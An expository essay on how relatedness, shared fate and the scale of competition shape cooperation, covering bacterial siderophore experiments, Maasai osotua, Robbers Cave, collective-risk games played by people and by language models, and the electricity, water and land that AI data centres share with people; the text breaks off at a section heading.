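In nature, animals that stay near their birthplace usually have both more relatives and more competition around them, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In 2004 three biologists at Edinburgh and Bath varied relatedness and local competition independently in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis. When iron is scarce, the bacterium releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Making them uses up some of a cell's resources, but any cell nearby can use them, which makes them a public good.

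The team used a normal strain as the cooperator and a mutant that makes none of the main siderophore as the cheat. The siderophore is green, so they could tell green cooperator colonies from white cheat colonies. They first checked that the siderophore had the right properties. Cheats outgrew cooperators when iron was plentiful. When iron was scarce, cultures containing cooperators grew denser than cultures of cheats alone, and cheats did better alongside cooperators.

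Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. The team started each tube from a single clone for high relatedness and from two clones for low relatedness. For global competition, they mixed all 12 cultures after a day's growth and drew the next round's founders at random, so tubes that had grown well contributed more founders. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube, however well it had grown. They ran four populations in each of the four combinations for six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations.

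Shou's toy example shows why the choice of founders matters. In the two unevenly mixed groups, cooperators gained overall only because the group with more of them grew twice as large. If each group had supplied the same number of founders for the next round, cooperators would have fallen from half to about 42 per cent, because the larger group's extra growth would not have given it more founders.

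The bacteria behaved as the theory predicts. Cooperators increased significantly only when relatedness was high and competition was global. Cheats increased in two of the other three combinations, and the proportions did not change significantly in the third. Relatedness had a weaker effect when competition was local. Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the final proportion of cooperators.

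Because the team imposed both conditions, this experiment is much better evidence of cause than the comparison of wasps. Its local competition was also very pure, since faster growth could not change the proportions of the strains when each tube contained a single strain and contributed equally. Natural populations probably lie somewhere between the local and global treatments.

Cooperation among these bacteria is bad for the patient, since siderophores appear to be important in how much harm an infection does. The team suggested that reducing transmission between patients could make competition more local, and so favour less cooperative, milder bacteria. A group that cooperates better to get what it needs may harm outsiders.

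### Students playing for money

Humans often cooperate with people who are not relatives, through reciprocity or for fear of punishment. *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006) extends the objection to this kind of cooperation, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, each player might earn 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. After ten rounds, two cooperators have 30 points each and two defectors have 10 each. If a cash prize goes to the highest scorers in the whole room, the cooperators have a good chance of winning. But if it goes to whichever of the two partners has more points, a tie at 30 is no better than a tie at 10, and a player can get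 ahead only by defecting while the other cooperates.

The experimenters had unrelated people play for cash prizes and varied whom they competed against. Players were less likely to cooperate when competition was more local. They concluded that people are most likely to cooperate when they meet repeatedly in small numbers but compete for resources with many others.

People may even pay to harm others. *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (Barker and Barclay, 2016) found that people did more harm when competition was local, even if they had earned the money they were playing with. In an interview on the study, PsyPost reports that players competing with only a few others would spend some of their own money to make those players lose more, but did not do so when competing with everyone. Under local competition, players were also more willing to harm members of their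 own group than outsiders, because they were competing with those members for the prize.

In the experiment from *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* (2026), people competed either only within isolated groups or across several groups. People in isolated groups often hurt one another. When competition extended across groups, people mainly hurt others to punish free-riding, rewarded those who helped, and cooperated more.

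Outside such artificial settings, the evidence is mixed. *The nasty neighbour effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reports that in two-person contests, people from 51 nations invested more in beating members of their own group than in beating outsiders or strangers. The same people could still trust and cooperate more with their compatriots. They competed hardest against members of their own group when they thought the group's resources were scarce, although the researchers only measured this perception and did not manipulate scarcity.

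Groups can become more cooperative when they compete with other groups. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a public goods game in which such competition greatly increased contributions within groups, and average earnings rose too. This happened even though the experimenters formed new groups each round, so players had no lasting partners. The people in a town may therefore quarrel over water if each household's share comes out of its neighbour's, but work together if they must secure the town's share of a river against a town upstream. In the second case there is still a conflict, but it is between the two towns.

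Kennedy appealed to the whole planet, which has no rival group to unite against. But *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* found that groups that only had to reach a set target cooperated as much as groups that competed with each other. So a common need could unite people without an enemy, if they have to meet it together and one person's success does not come at another's expense. Air is a poor example either way, because one person's breathing leaves practically as much for everyone else.

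### Different needs, same land

By Darwin's reasoning, an AI system's closest rivals are other AI systems, which need the same chips and power. Lo and Zhao relate their point about rival AI lineages to the effects of local competition. If a lineage's help to humans benefits every lineage equally, that lineage is in much the same position as the sister who gave up a daughter.

Different needs remove some causes of conflict between AI systems and people, but sharing even one scarce resource can make them rivals. Two species with different diets, for example, can still compete for the same few nesting holes. AI systems and people already use the same electricity and water, and a field covered with solar panels can't also grow much wheat. How much this matters depends on the supply and on how much each side uses as it grows. Some people propose that AI and humans live in separate habitats so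 that they share fewer resources.

If such a separation worked, it would remove the rivalry without giving either side a reason to want the other to do well. *Paramecium bursaria* and its competitor could live in the same tube because they fed in different parts of it, and neither had to help the other.

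## Maasai herders and helping according to need

Different circumstances can also give two parties a reason to help each other. If they run short at different times, each can help when the other is in trouble, and both may do better than they would alone. The Maasai, who herd cattle in Kenya and Tanzania, help each other in this way through an institution they call *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord".

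### Giving without keeping accounts

A herder asks an osotua partner for help only when he is in real need, and only for as much as he needs. The partner must give it if he can do so without endangering his own herd. He usually gives livestock, but any sort of gift or favour is possible, according to Anthropology News. The gift creates no debt, and *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* reports that Maasai consider it inappropriate even to use the verb "to pay" about osotua. Aktipis notes that if one partner has better luck year after year, the animals may go mostly from him to the other.

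Many of these partnerships grow out of childhood friendships. Maasai say that nobody can break the bond, so herders have reason to choose carefully. They often look for a partner who lives in a different environment. The highlands get more rain but have more disease than the lowlands, so a year that ruins one partner may spare the other.

Maasai also make loans, which they call *esile*, or debt. The borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one he received, and if he dies before repaying, his heirs inherit the debt. A creditor can forgive it, but he may then call the debtor *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which is a mild public reproach.

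Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues compared the two systems in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (2016) using an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each individual follows a few simple rules. Two households start with 70 cattle each and need at least 64 to live on. Each herd grows by an average of 3.4 per cent a year, and drought or disease occasionally kills part of it. An osotua household asks for cattle when it falls below 64, and gives whatever its partner requests as long as this leaves it with at least 64. A debt-keeping household also asks when it falls below 64, but its partner lends only up to a limit, and refuses if an earlier loan is unpaid or was repaid too slowly.

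Herds lasted longest in osotua pairs, followed by debt-keeping pairs and then pairs that exchanged nothing. Every household survived when losses were very small, and none did when they were very large. Osotua had its clearest advantage when a disaster killed 20 to 30 per cent of a herd, or when disasters struck in 5 to 10 per cent of years. In an earlier version of the model, osotua pairs outlasted pairs that transferred animals at similar rates but without regard to need, which showed that the timing of gifts matters.

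| Rule | Correlation between partners' survival times | Inequality of wealth (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | about 0 | 0.576 |
| Debt-keeping | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Osotua | 0.54 | 0.418 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The correlations matter more here. In the simulation, disasters strike each herd separately, so without exchange one household's survival is unrelated to the other's. Once the households help each other, they tend to survive or fail together. Cooperation therefore gives them a shared fate, whereas the usual intuition is that people cooperate because they already share one.

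Neither rule consistently did better than no exchange unless households gave in at least 80 per cent of the cases where the rule required it. Choosing between the rules is also a coordination problem, because a household gains nothing by switching to osotua while its partner still keeps accounts. Each needs to know that the other will switch too, and a norm that every Maasai herder knows can provide that assurance.

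The households in this model follow their rules automatically, so it shows that osotua works for pairs who practise it, but not that herders would keep practising it. In osotua, a cheat is someone who asks without needing or refuses when able to give. A later model found that refusing always hurt the refuser in the long term, while greedy requests did the asker little or no harm, so greed may be the harder problem. Maasai expect partners to show restraint and to look after their herds responsibly. Cattle are also hard to hide. A herder could conceal his wealth by leaving animals in someone else's herd, but among 183 Mukogodo Maasai men in Kenya, the number of animals in a man's herd and the number he owned correlated at 0.98.

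### When everyone loses cattle at once

Suppose two herders each have 80 cattle and need at least 64. Disease kills 30 per cent of one herd, which leaves its owner with 56. His partner gives him 8, so they end up with 64 and 72, and both can carry on. If a drought kills 30 per cent of both herds instead, each man has 56, and neither can give any cattle without falling further below the minimum.

Suppose that each herder has a 1 in 10 chance of such a loss each year. Alone, he would fall short in 10 per cent of years. If he has a partner whose losses are independent of his, he falls short only when both have a loss, which happens in 1 per cent of years. If the partner also has a loss in half of the herder's bad years, the figure rises to 5 per cent. If their losses always coincide, it is 10 per cent, the same as without a partner.

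Giving has a cost even in the good case. The partner who gave away 8 cattle would fall below 64 after losing just over 11 per cent of his remaining herd, whereas before the gift he could have lost 20 per cent. Aktipis expresses the trade-off by rewriting Hamilton's rule, with Roberts's stake in place of relatedness:

*s* > 1/*d*

Here *s* is the giver's stake in the recipient, and *d* is the ratio of the recipient's need to the giver's. If the 8 cattle are worth ten times as much to a man who has lost part of his herd as they are to the giver, a stake of just over 0.1 is enough to make the gift worthwhile. After a drought that hits both equally, *d* is 1, so the giver would need a stake greater than 1, meaning that he would gain more from his partner's survival than from his own. Aktipis suggests that this may be true of some individuals who are past reproducing, but few partners would meet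 the condition.

Later simulations extended the comparison to networks of 30 to 100 households and varied the chance that a disaster would strike them all at once. As that chance rose, fewer households survived and osotua lost its advantage over debt-keeping. Above a probability of about 0.7, the two rules did equally badly. Having more partners helps as long as some of them escape the disaster. *Need-based transfers on a network*, by Hao, Armbruster and colleagues, extended osotua from pairs to networks. Households lasted longer if they had more connections and if those in need asked their wealthiest partner.

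The Maasai call a nineteen-year period in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries *Emutai*, "the wiping out". Drought and epidemics killed people and livestock across a large area, social relations broke down, and sections of the Maasai fought a civil war. During those years, a herder with several osotua partners might have found none who could help.

People who stop sharing in a disaster may still be willing to share. During a severe famine in the 1960s, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull saw strikingly little sharing among the Ik of northeastern Uganda, even between close relatives, and he attributed this to their culture. Later researchers found that Ik culture encourages sharing and that the Ik routinely give to people in need when they can, so it seems they shared so little because the famine had left them without the means to help.

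So exposure to the same danger can weaken one of the main reasons to cooperate. Kennedy's example of air is an extreme case, because if the air became unbreathable for everyone, nobody would have any to spare. An AI system might protect people against famine better than other people could, because it does not eat and could keep working after a failed harvest. Copies of one system, however, would be poor insurance for each other if a single fault could stop them all. In osotua, both herders need cattle but suffer misfortunes separately, so either can rescue the other with the same animals. People and AI systems need different things, so they could insure each other only if each could supply what the other lacked in an emergency.

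How people help each other also depends on how predictable their needs are. Aktipis and colleagues point out that if one person always runs short on Tuesdays and another on Fridays, the two can easily trade favours and keep count. Ranchers in the American Southwest do this with routine work such as branding, and most expect neighbours to return the labour. But after an injury or a death, most help without expecting anything in return except similar help if they ever need it.

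### Measuring a sense of shared fate

Aktipis and colleagues use osotua as an example in their 2018 article on fitness interdependence. They argue that neither kinship nor reciprocity fully explains why people help others without expecting anything back, and that many such acts make sense if the helper has a stake in the other person's welfare. Soldiers in the same unit have such a stake, and institutions such as marriage and osotua can create one between people who had none. They suggest that people may express this stake by using family terms for non-relatives, as the Maasai do when they name a friendship after the umbilical cord.

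People have to recognise a stake before they can act on it, and working out who matters to their future takes effort. Syme and Balliet cite a 2023 model by Colnaghi, Santos, Van Lange and Balliet in which natural selection can favour an ability to infer interdependence, provided that interdependence varies enough to make the inference worth the effort. Suppose again that helping takes 2 from the helper and gives the recipient 5. Someone has a stake of 0.6 in half of the people he meets, so helping one of them brings him a net gain of 1. He has no stake in the other half, so helping one of them loses him 2. If he helps everyone, he loses 0.5 per meeting on average, and if he helps nobody, he gains nothing. If he can tell the two groups apart, he gains 0.5 per meeting, so the ability benefits him as long as it uses up less than that. If he had a stake of 0.6 in everybody, he could simply help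 everyone and would not need the ability.

Researchers can rarely measure how one person affects another's survival and reproduction, so they usually ask people what they believe. Three of the six items on the shared-fate scale measure perceived shared fate, the belief that another's gains and losses will become one's own, with statements such as "My neighborhood and I rise and fall together". The other three measure emotional shared fate, for instance whether people feel good when their neighbourhood succeeds. These emotional items come close to measuring whether someone cares about others. If they predict helping, this may show only that people help those they care about, whether or not their fortunes are connected.

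*Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) used two of the six items to follow how people responded to a common danger. The researchers surveyed 1,006 people, mostly in Europe and North America, up to 14 times between March and August 2020. They asked, for example, whether participants would let a neighbour move in with them for a week if the neighbour's home was unliveable.

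Over those months, people came to believe more strongly that they and their neighbours would rise and fall together, but they became less willing to take a neighbour in and less likely to agree that helping a neighbour in need was right. These changes were all small. An infectious disease is an unusual common danger because, unlike an earthquake, it can spread from one neighbour to another. Participants with a strong sense of shared fate remained more willing to help than those with little.

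That last result is weaker support for the theory than it may appear. The correlation between perceived shared fate with neighbours and willingness to take one in was 0.29 when comparing different people, but only 0.12 when comparing the same person at different times. If a growing sense of shared fate made people much more helpful, the second figure should be larger. The first may be higher simply because some people both feel close to others and like to help. Guevara Beltran and colleagues also chose their two items because these had the strongest correlations with helping in the first survey, which probably makes the link look somewhat stronger than it is. All the helping was also hypothetical, so nobody actually had to take in a neighbour.

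*Sources of Fitness Interdependence Associated with Shared Fate and Cooperation* studies the Mayangna, who live by small-scale farming in Nicaragua. It examines ten things that might make two people's welfare depend on each other. Eight were associated with a sense of shared fate, but only being related, eating together and working together to produce food were still associated with it after controlling for the others. People who felt more shared fate with a partner were considerably more willing to forgo money to buy that partner rice. This is better evidence about real behaviour than an answer about a hypothetical guest, but it is still a correlation. People may eat and work with those they already like, and buy them rice for the same reason.

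Attachment can also create shared fate in an emergency by making one person's survival depend on another's. Guevara Beltran and colleagues cite research on fires in which people who were with a friend or spouse were 55 per cent more likely to die if that person died, compared with people who had no ties to others in the fire. This is probably because people who are close leave a burning building together, while those without such ties leave alone.

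### Helping people whose fortunes are separate

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people ever help purely for another's sake. According to the empathy-altruism model, empathic concern, or sympathy for someone in need, can lead them to do so. In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues countered that the conditions that produce empathic concern also make people feel that they and the other person overlap, so they are partly helping themselves. In three studies, empathic concern no longer affected willingness to help once the researchers accounted for this feeling of "oneness".

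Even if they were right, this would not show that helping requires a common fate, because people can feel oneness with a stranger whose fortunes will never affect their own. The feeling may even be part of what it is like to care about someone.

*Empathic concern motivates willingness to help in the absence of interdependence* is both the title and the conclusion of a 2024 paper by Guevara Beltran, Shiota and Aktipis. That finding is harder to reconcile with the strong claim that cooperative dispositions need a common fate, and it is notable because Aktipis is also a leading proponent of fitness interdependence as an explanation of human helping. Interdependence and sympathy may therefore be partial substitutes. A herder has a reason to keep his partner in business even if he feels little for him, while someone who feels sorry for a stranger may want to help without having any stake in the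 stranger's welfare. However, the finding concerns willingness, and people can overstate how generous they would be when helping requires no sacrifice.

Helping others in need may also make people more disposed to feel empathic concern, as Guevara Beltran (2023) concluded in the dissertation *Helping in Times of Need Increases Dispositional Empathic Concern Over Time*. It builds on earlier work suggesting that people with lower incomes are more likely to use mutual aid to manage risk, and that this makes them more empathetic and readier to help. If so, needing one another could help people develop a concern for others that extends to relationships where they need nothing.

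The 2024 finding counts against the strong claim if the claim means that people help only those whose fortunes are tied to their own. It leaves open the possibility that people are disposed to help because their ancestors needed one another. According to Syme and Balliet, that dependence was unusual among apes. Human mothers rely on many other people to hold, feed and provide for their children, while great ape mothers guard their infants closely and feed them alone. Human foragers also pool food and hunt together more than any other ape does. Sympathy that evolved in such groups could now extend to strangers who will never repay it. Surveys can compare people who depend on each other more or less today, but they cannot show whether the disposition to help could have arisen without dependence, because every participant has inherited the same evolutionary history.

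## Human groups that win or lose together

Researchers can go beyond surveys by giving strangers a common fate and observing what they do. The best-known experiment of this kind took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma.

### The boys at Robbers Cave

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team brought 22 boys to the camp, most of them 11 years old. The boys had similar middle-class backgrounds, and each came from a different school. The team divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart at first. Then the team had them compete for prizes that only one group could win. Soon the groups were calling each other names, raiding each other's cabins and burning flags.

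Both groups needed the same water and ate in the same mess hall, but this did nothing to unite them, and some meals turned into food fights. The staff also arranged for the groups to spend time together without competing, but according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, this did little to reduce the tension.

Then the camp's drinking water stopped running. It all came from a reservoir on a nearby mountain, and the staff blamed vandals. According to the website Age of the Sage, the two groups searched the pipes separately, getting thirstier, until they found that the tank was almost full and the problem was at its outlet. They then worked on it together. Sherif called such a task a superordinate goal, one that both groups want and neither can reach alone. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) concluded in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that a series of these tasks reduced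 the hostility, although the first did not end it. By the end of the camp, many more boys counted members of the other group among their friends.

The boys had needed water just as much before the supply broke, so a common need cannot explain the change. Each group had a reason to want the other to fail while they were competing for prizes, but the broken water supply gave them a reason to want each other's help. The supposed vandals complicate this explanation because they also gave the boys a common enemy.

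Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, found from interviews and the team's records that the staff did a great deal to produce the conflict. Sherif had tried a similar experiment in 1953 and written it off as a failure. The boys at that camp made friends before the staff split them up, and they resented the separation. When a winning team congratulated the losers, its counsellor called the boys "soft". Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. One boy found a notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment and the boys were expected to fight.

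For the 1954 camp, Sherif's student O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. The staff inflated scores to keep the rivalry going and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared those boys would go home if they lost.

These interventions undermine the idea that the two groups became enemies on their own. They weaken the finding about the water less, but that finding has other problems. Sherif studied only one pair of groups, 22 boys in all, and had no second pair whose tournament ended without an emergency afterward. Perry reports that the boys were relieved when the competition was over, so they might have made peace anyway.

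### A disaster that takes everyone's money

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised a game that puts many groups in the same danger under the same rules. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes it in a review of such experiments. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others, then sees what everyone paid. If the fund holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they may lose all of it. Milinski's team called this a collective-risk social dilemma and ran it with three levels of risk.

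| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |

At a 10 per cent risk, players could expect to keep more money by letting the group fail. At 90 per cent, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4, so even a selfish player should have been willing to pay up to €36 to avert the disaster. Six such players could easily have raised the €120 needed, but half of the groups failed.

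A selfish player might still hold back because his best choice depends on what the others pay. If the other five pay €100 in total, he can add €20 and be sure of keeping €20. If they pay only €60, the group will miss the target even if he pays his whole €40, and anything he pays only reduces what he might keep. If they pay the full €120, he does best to pay nothing and keep his €40. So he has a reason to wait and see what they do. But waiting is dangerous for the group because the six players can pay at most €24 a round. If nobody has paid anything after five rounds, everyone must pay the maximum in every round that remains.

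Hurlstone and colleagues note that the groups that failed when the risk of loss was 90 per cent came close to the target, which is the worst way to fail. In a group that stops at €118, each player can expect to keep about €2, half of what they could have expected if nobody had paid.

The players share a fate in the disaster, but if one of them lost their savings some other way, the others would lose nothing. Each would also prefer the others to pay more, so they are rivals over who should pay.

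Groups do better when players can tell each other how much they plan to pay. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) ran the game at a 50 per cent risk and let players in some groups announce their planned payments twice. These pledges were not binding, but 70 per cent of the groups that made them reached the target, compared with 50 per cent of those that could not. In another version, the researchers forced half the players to make large payments in the first three rounds and the rest to pay nothing. There, 20 per cent of groups succeeded without pledges and 60 per cent with them.

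The risk of smaller losses along the way has had mixed effects on whether groups reach the final target. Milinski and colleagues (2011) gave some groups a halfway target, with a risk of modest losses if they missed it. Among groups of only poor players, the share that reached the final target rose from 0 to 33 per cent, but among groups of rich and poor players it rose only from 60 to 67 per cent. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups that faced such losses reached the final target as often as groups that did not.

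Researchers have used the game mainly to study climate policy. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, reviewed 165 sources and found that 67 used a threshold game of this kind. More than half of all the studies recruited only students, and just 17 let players communicate. In most of them, players cooperated by handing over money, whereas limiting climate change often requires people to give up something they enjoy. Two studies compared players' choices in a game with their donations towards carbon credits, and found that the choices may not predict the donations well. The games are good evidence about how incentives affect strangers in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about how a town would behave in a drought.

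### When some people have less to lose

Everyone in Milinski's original game had the same money and faced the same risk. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West (2013) changed both. They gave two players in each group 80 units and the other four 20 each, which left the group's total at 240 and the target at 120. Hurlstone and colleagues report that 88 per cent of groups of equals succeeded. Among the unequal groups, 63 per cent succeeded when rich and poor faced the same risk, 75 per cent when the rich faced a greater risk, and 13 per cent when the poor did.

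Each of these figures comes from eight groups, so the first three do not differ reliably, but the collapse in the last case is too large to attribute to chance. When rich and poor players faced the same risk, the rich paid in 56 per cent of their money on average. When the poor faced a higher risk, the rich paid in 36 per cent, or about 58 units between the two. The four poor players would have had to give up 78 per cent of their money to make up the rest.

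In one version, the rich still had a reason to pay. They had a 65 per cent chance of losing everything if the group failed, and the poor had a 95 per cent chance. A rich player would keep 40 units for certain if everyone paid half, but could expect to keep only 28 if nobody paid. In the other version, the rich had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything, so they could expect to keep 40 units either way. Their incentive was weaker than in the other conditions, and groups failed even in the first version, where cooperation still benefited everyone.

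Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, tested 510 students and got a different result. Only 38 per cent of groups whose members faced equal losses in a disaster reached the target, against 67 per cent of groups in which some players would lose 90 per cent of their savings and others 60 per cent. The researchers had expected groups with equal losses to do best because their members could split the payments equally, but most of the successful groups with unequal losses also shared the payments about equally. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it would be unsafe to conclude that unequal losses help, though there is no sign that they hurt.

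Waichman and colleagues also combined the two inequalities, as Burton-Chellew and his colleagues had. Three players had €48 and would lose 60 per cent of their savings in a disaster, and three had €32 and would lose 90 per cent. A group that failed to raise €120 had a two-in-three chance of disaster. Players who cared only about their own average winnings would each pay at most €19.20, for a total of €115.20, just short of the target. Even so, 59 per cent of the groups reached it. These groups may have done so much better than those in the earlier experiment because the wealth gap was smaller, with the rich having one and a half times as much as the poor instead of four times as much.

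People may also care about why someone else is in more danger. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2025), groups of four people with £10 each had to raise £24 together. If they failed, two players had a 50 per cent chance of losing what they had left and the other two had a 90 per cent chance. When a lottery assigned these risks, 76 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with 40 per cent when performance on a task assigned them.

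The safer players in this experiment paid about as much as the others, although an equal share was a bad deal for them. If they paid £6 they would keep £4, but if they paid nothing they could expect to keep £5 even if the group failed. Their lower exposure did not stop them from helping. Players' beliefs about why exposure differed seem to have mattered more than the difference itself, at least when the amounts were small.

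In other experiments, the loss fell on someone else or players could escape it. In one by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013), players who reached the target received a further €45. Seven out of ten groups succeeded when they would get this money the next day, but none did when the researchers would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. Players in the tree-planting groups could still lose something they might value, but it was no longer their own money.

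In an international study from 2026, players could contribute to a public solution or pay for a private one that protected only themselves. The University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out* reports that poor players put 40 per cent of their funds into the public solution and rich players 31 per cent. The odds of losing everything were more than five times higher for the poor, and inequality had grown in every country by the end of the game. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a partner becoming self-sufficient. Players who bought their own protection no longer needed the group to succeed, though the rich did not turn against the poor.

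### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in all these games knew exactly how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge but kept the shared loss. In their single-round game, each player in a group of ten could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 for a common pool. Every chip in the pool returned €0.05 to each player. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

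Eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips needed was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200, nine out of ten groups did nothing to reduce the chance of the loss, and the tenth reduced it from 100 per cent to 93.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the target is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth must buy 15 to prevent disaster. The last of these costs him €1 and saves him €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also returns him 5 cents, so he pays €1 for a benefit of 20 cents. A selfish player therefore buys no €1 chips. Without them the group can buy at most 100 chips, so disaster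 is certain. A cheap chip then costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5, so ten selfish players would buy nothing. Yet each chip after the hundredth is worth €2 to the ten players together, twice what it costs.

By this reasoning, a little uncertainty should do no harm. If the possible targets span 10 chips, one more chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer. If they span 20, it is worth only 80 cents, less than its price. A chip should stop being worth its price at a range of about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a second experiment, published in 2014. When the target lay between 145 and 155 chips, four out of ten groups ruled out disaster and the rest reduced the risk. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided disaster.

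Every player stood to lose the same €15 in both the games that succeeded and those that failed, so a shared loss was not enough to produce cooperation. Each player also needed to know that their own contribution could decide the outcome. In many real dangers, nobody can know that. For example, Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists are quite uncertain about how much warming would be dangerous.

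### Language models in the same game

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game. They chose models that companies might use in large numbers, each from a different developer. Each group consisted of six copies of the same model, and before each round every copy received the rules and a record of all payments so far. The risk of disaster ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

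Human groups had never reached the target at a 10 per cent risk and had reached it half the time at 90 per cent. Four of the five models paid about half their money at every level of risk above zero. An extremely cautious player might do the same, so the game with no risk is a better test. Four models still paid in that game, even though nobody could lose anything and the money in the fund benefited no one.

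| Model | Average paid at zero risk, out of 40 | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games at all risk levels that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

These payments look something like a cooperative disposition because they continue where they bring no reward, but they also continue where they help nobody, so concern for the other players cannot explain them. Huynh and colleagues call the behaviour a default. In three of the four models that had it, most of it disappeared when the models were told that the player cared only about its own payoff. The baker who drives the old miller to hospital would not stop helping him so easily. The savings also existed only in the prompt, so no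 model had anything of its own to lose, and the experiment tested how models respond to a description of shared danger.

Ignorance of the payoffs does not seem to be the whole explanation. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which choice would earn more and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments in the game hardly changed.

The average payment can also hide ways that a default fails. Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always just missed the target. It also caused mixed groups to fail. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups with five Gemini players and one Qwen player did. Each Gemini player paid exactly its share, which left no margin if another player paid less. Groups with a Grok player usually succeeded because Grok paid far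 more than its share, which also left it with less than any of its partners.

People may one day leave such decisions to AI systems. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people playing this game reached the target more often when they delegated their choices to artificial agents. They also cite work on a simpler version of the game, in which three language models wrote the strategies and successful strategies spread by imitation. In that version, larger groups ended up selfish and poor.

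Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their own games to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy higher earners. Two players in the same group face the same disaster, so the one that paid less can expect to end up with more. In a population of six agents, all in one group, copying therefore favours Qwen, which paid the least relative to its partners. At a 90 per cent risk, groups of models selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups chosen at random.

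In a population of 30 agents that formed groups at random, Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk. Among the bacteria that shared an iron scavenger, cooperators similarly gained only when they competed with bacteria outside their own tube. Gemini's advantage is less secure than theirs, because it disappeared when the calculation assumed that agents paid little attention to differences in earnings. When agents were assumed to copy higher earners more strongly, Gemini overtook Qwen in populations as small as seven or eight.

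## Data centres and towns: what AI needs now and who supplies it

The models that played that game ran in data centres and used real electricity. A language model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until chips process it. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, lists the main parts of a data centre as servers, storage, networking equipment, cooling, a grid connection, and batteries and generators for when the grid fails.

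The newest AI equipment concentrates these needs in very little space. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and have to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026).

| What AI needs | Do people need it too? | Who supplies it now? |
|---|---|---|
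| Electricity | Yes, for homes, hospitals and water pumps | Power companies and their workers |
| Cooling | Yes, where it uses up fresh water | Engineers, and sometimes a water utility |
| Chips | Not to stay alive | Miners, refiners and chip-factory staff |
| Land and buildings | Yes, for housing and farming | Landowners and builders |
| Repair | Yes, but as medicine rather than spare parts | Technicians |
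| Money | Yes | Customers, investors and lenders |

AI's needs only partly overlap with ours. It doesn't need food or breathable air. A data centre that sheds its heat outdoors needs cool air, but pure nitrogen would work just as well (a gas-fired power station does need oxygen). If the air that Kennedy spoke of became unbreathable, many of the machines could keep running at first. They would fail later, as fuel ran out and parts broke, because the people who supply both would be dead. AI therefore shares our fate at present, mainly because it depends on human labour.

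### How much electricity and water

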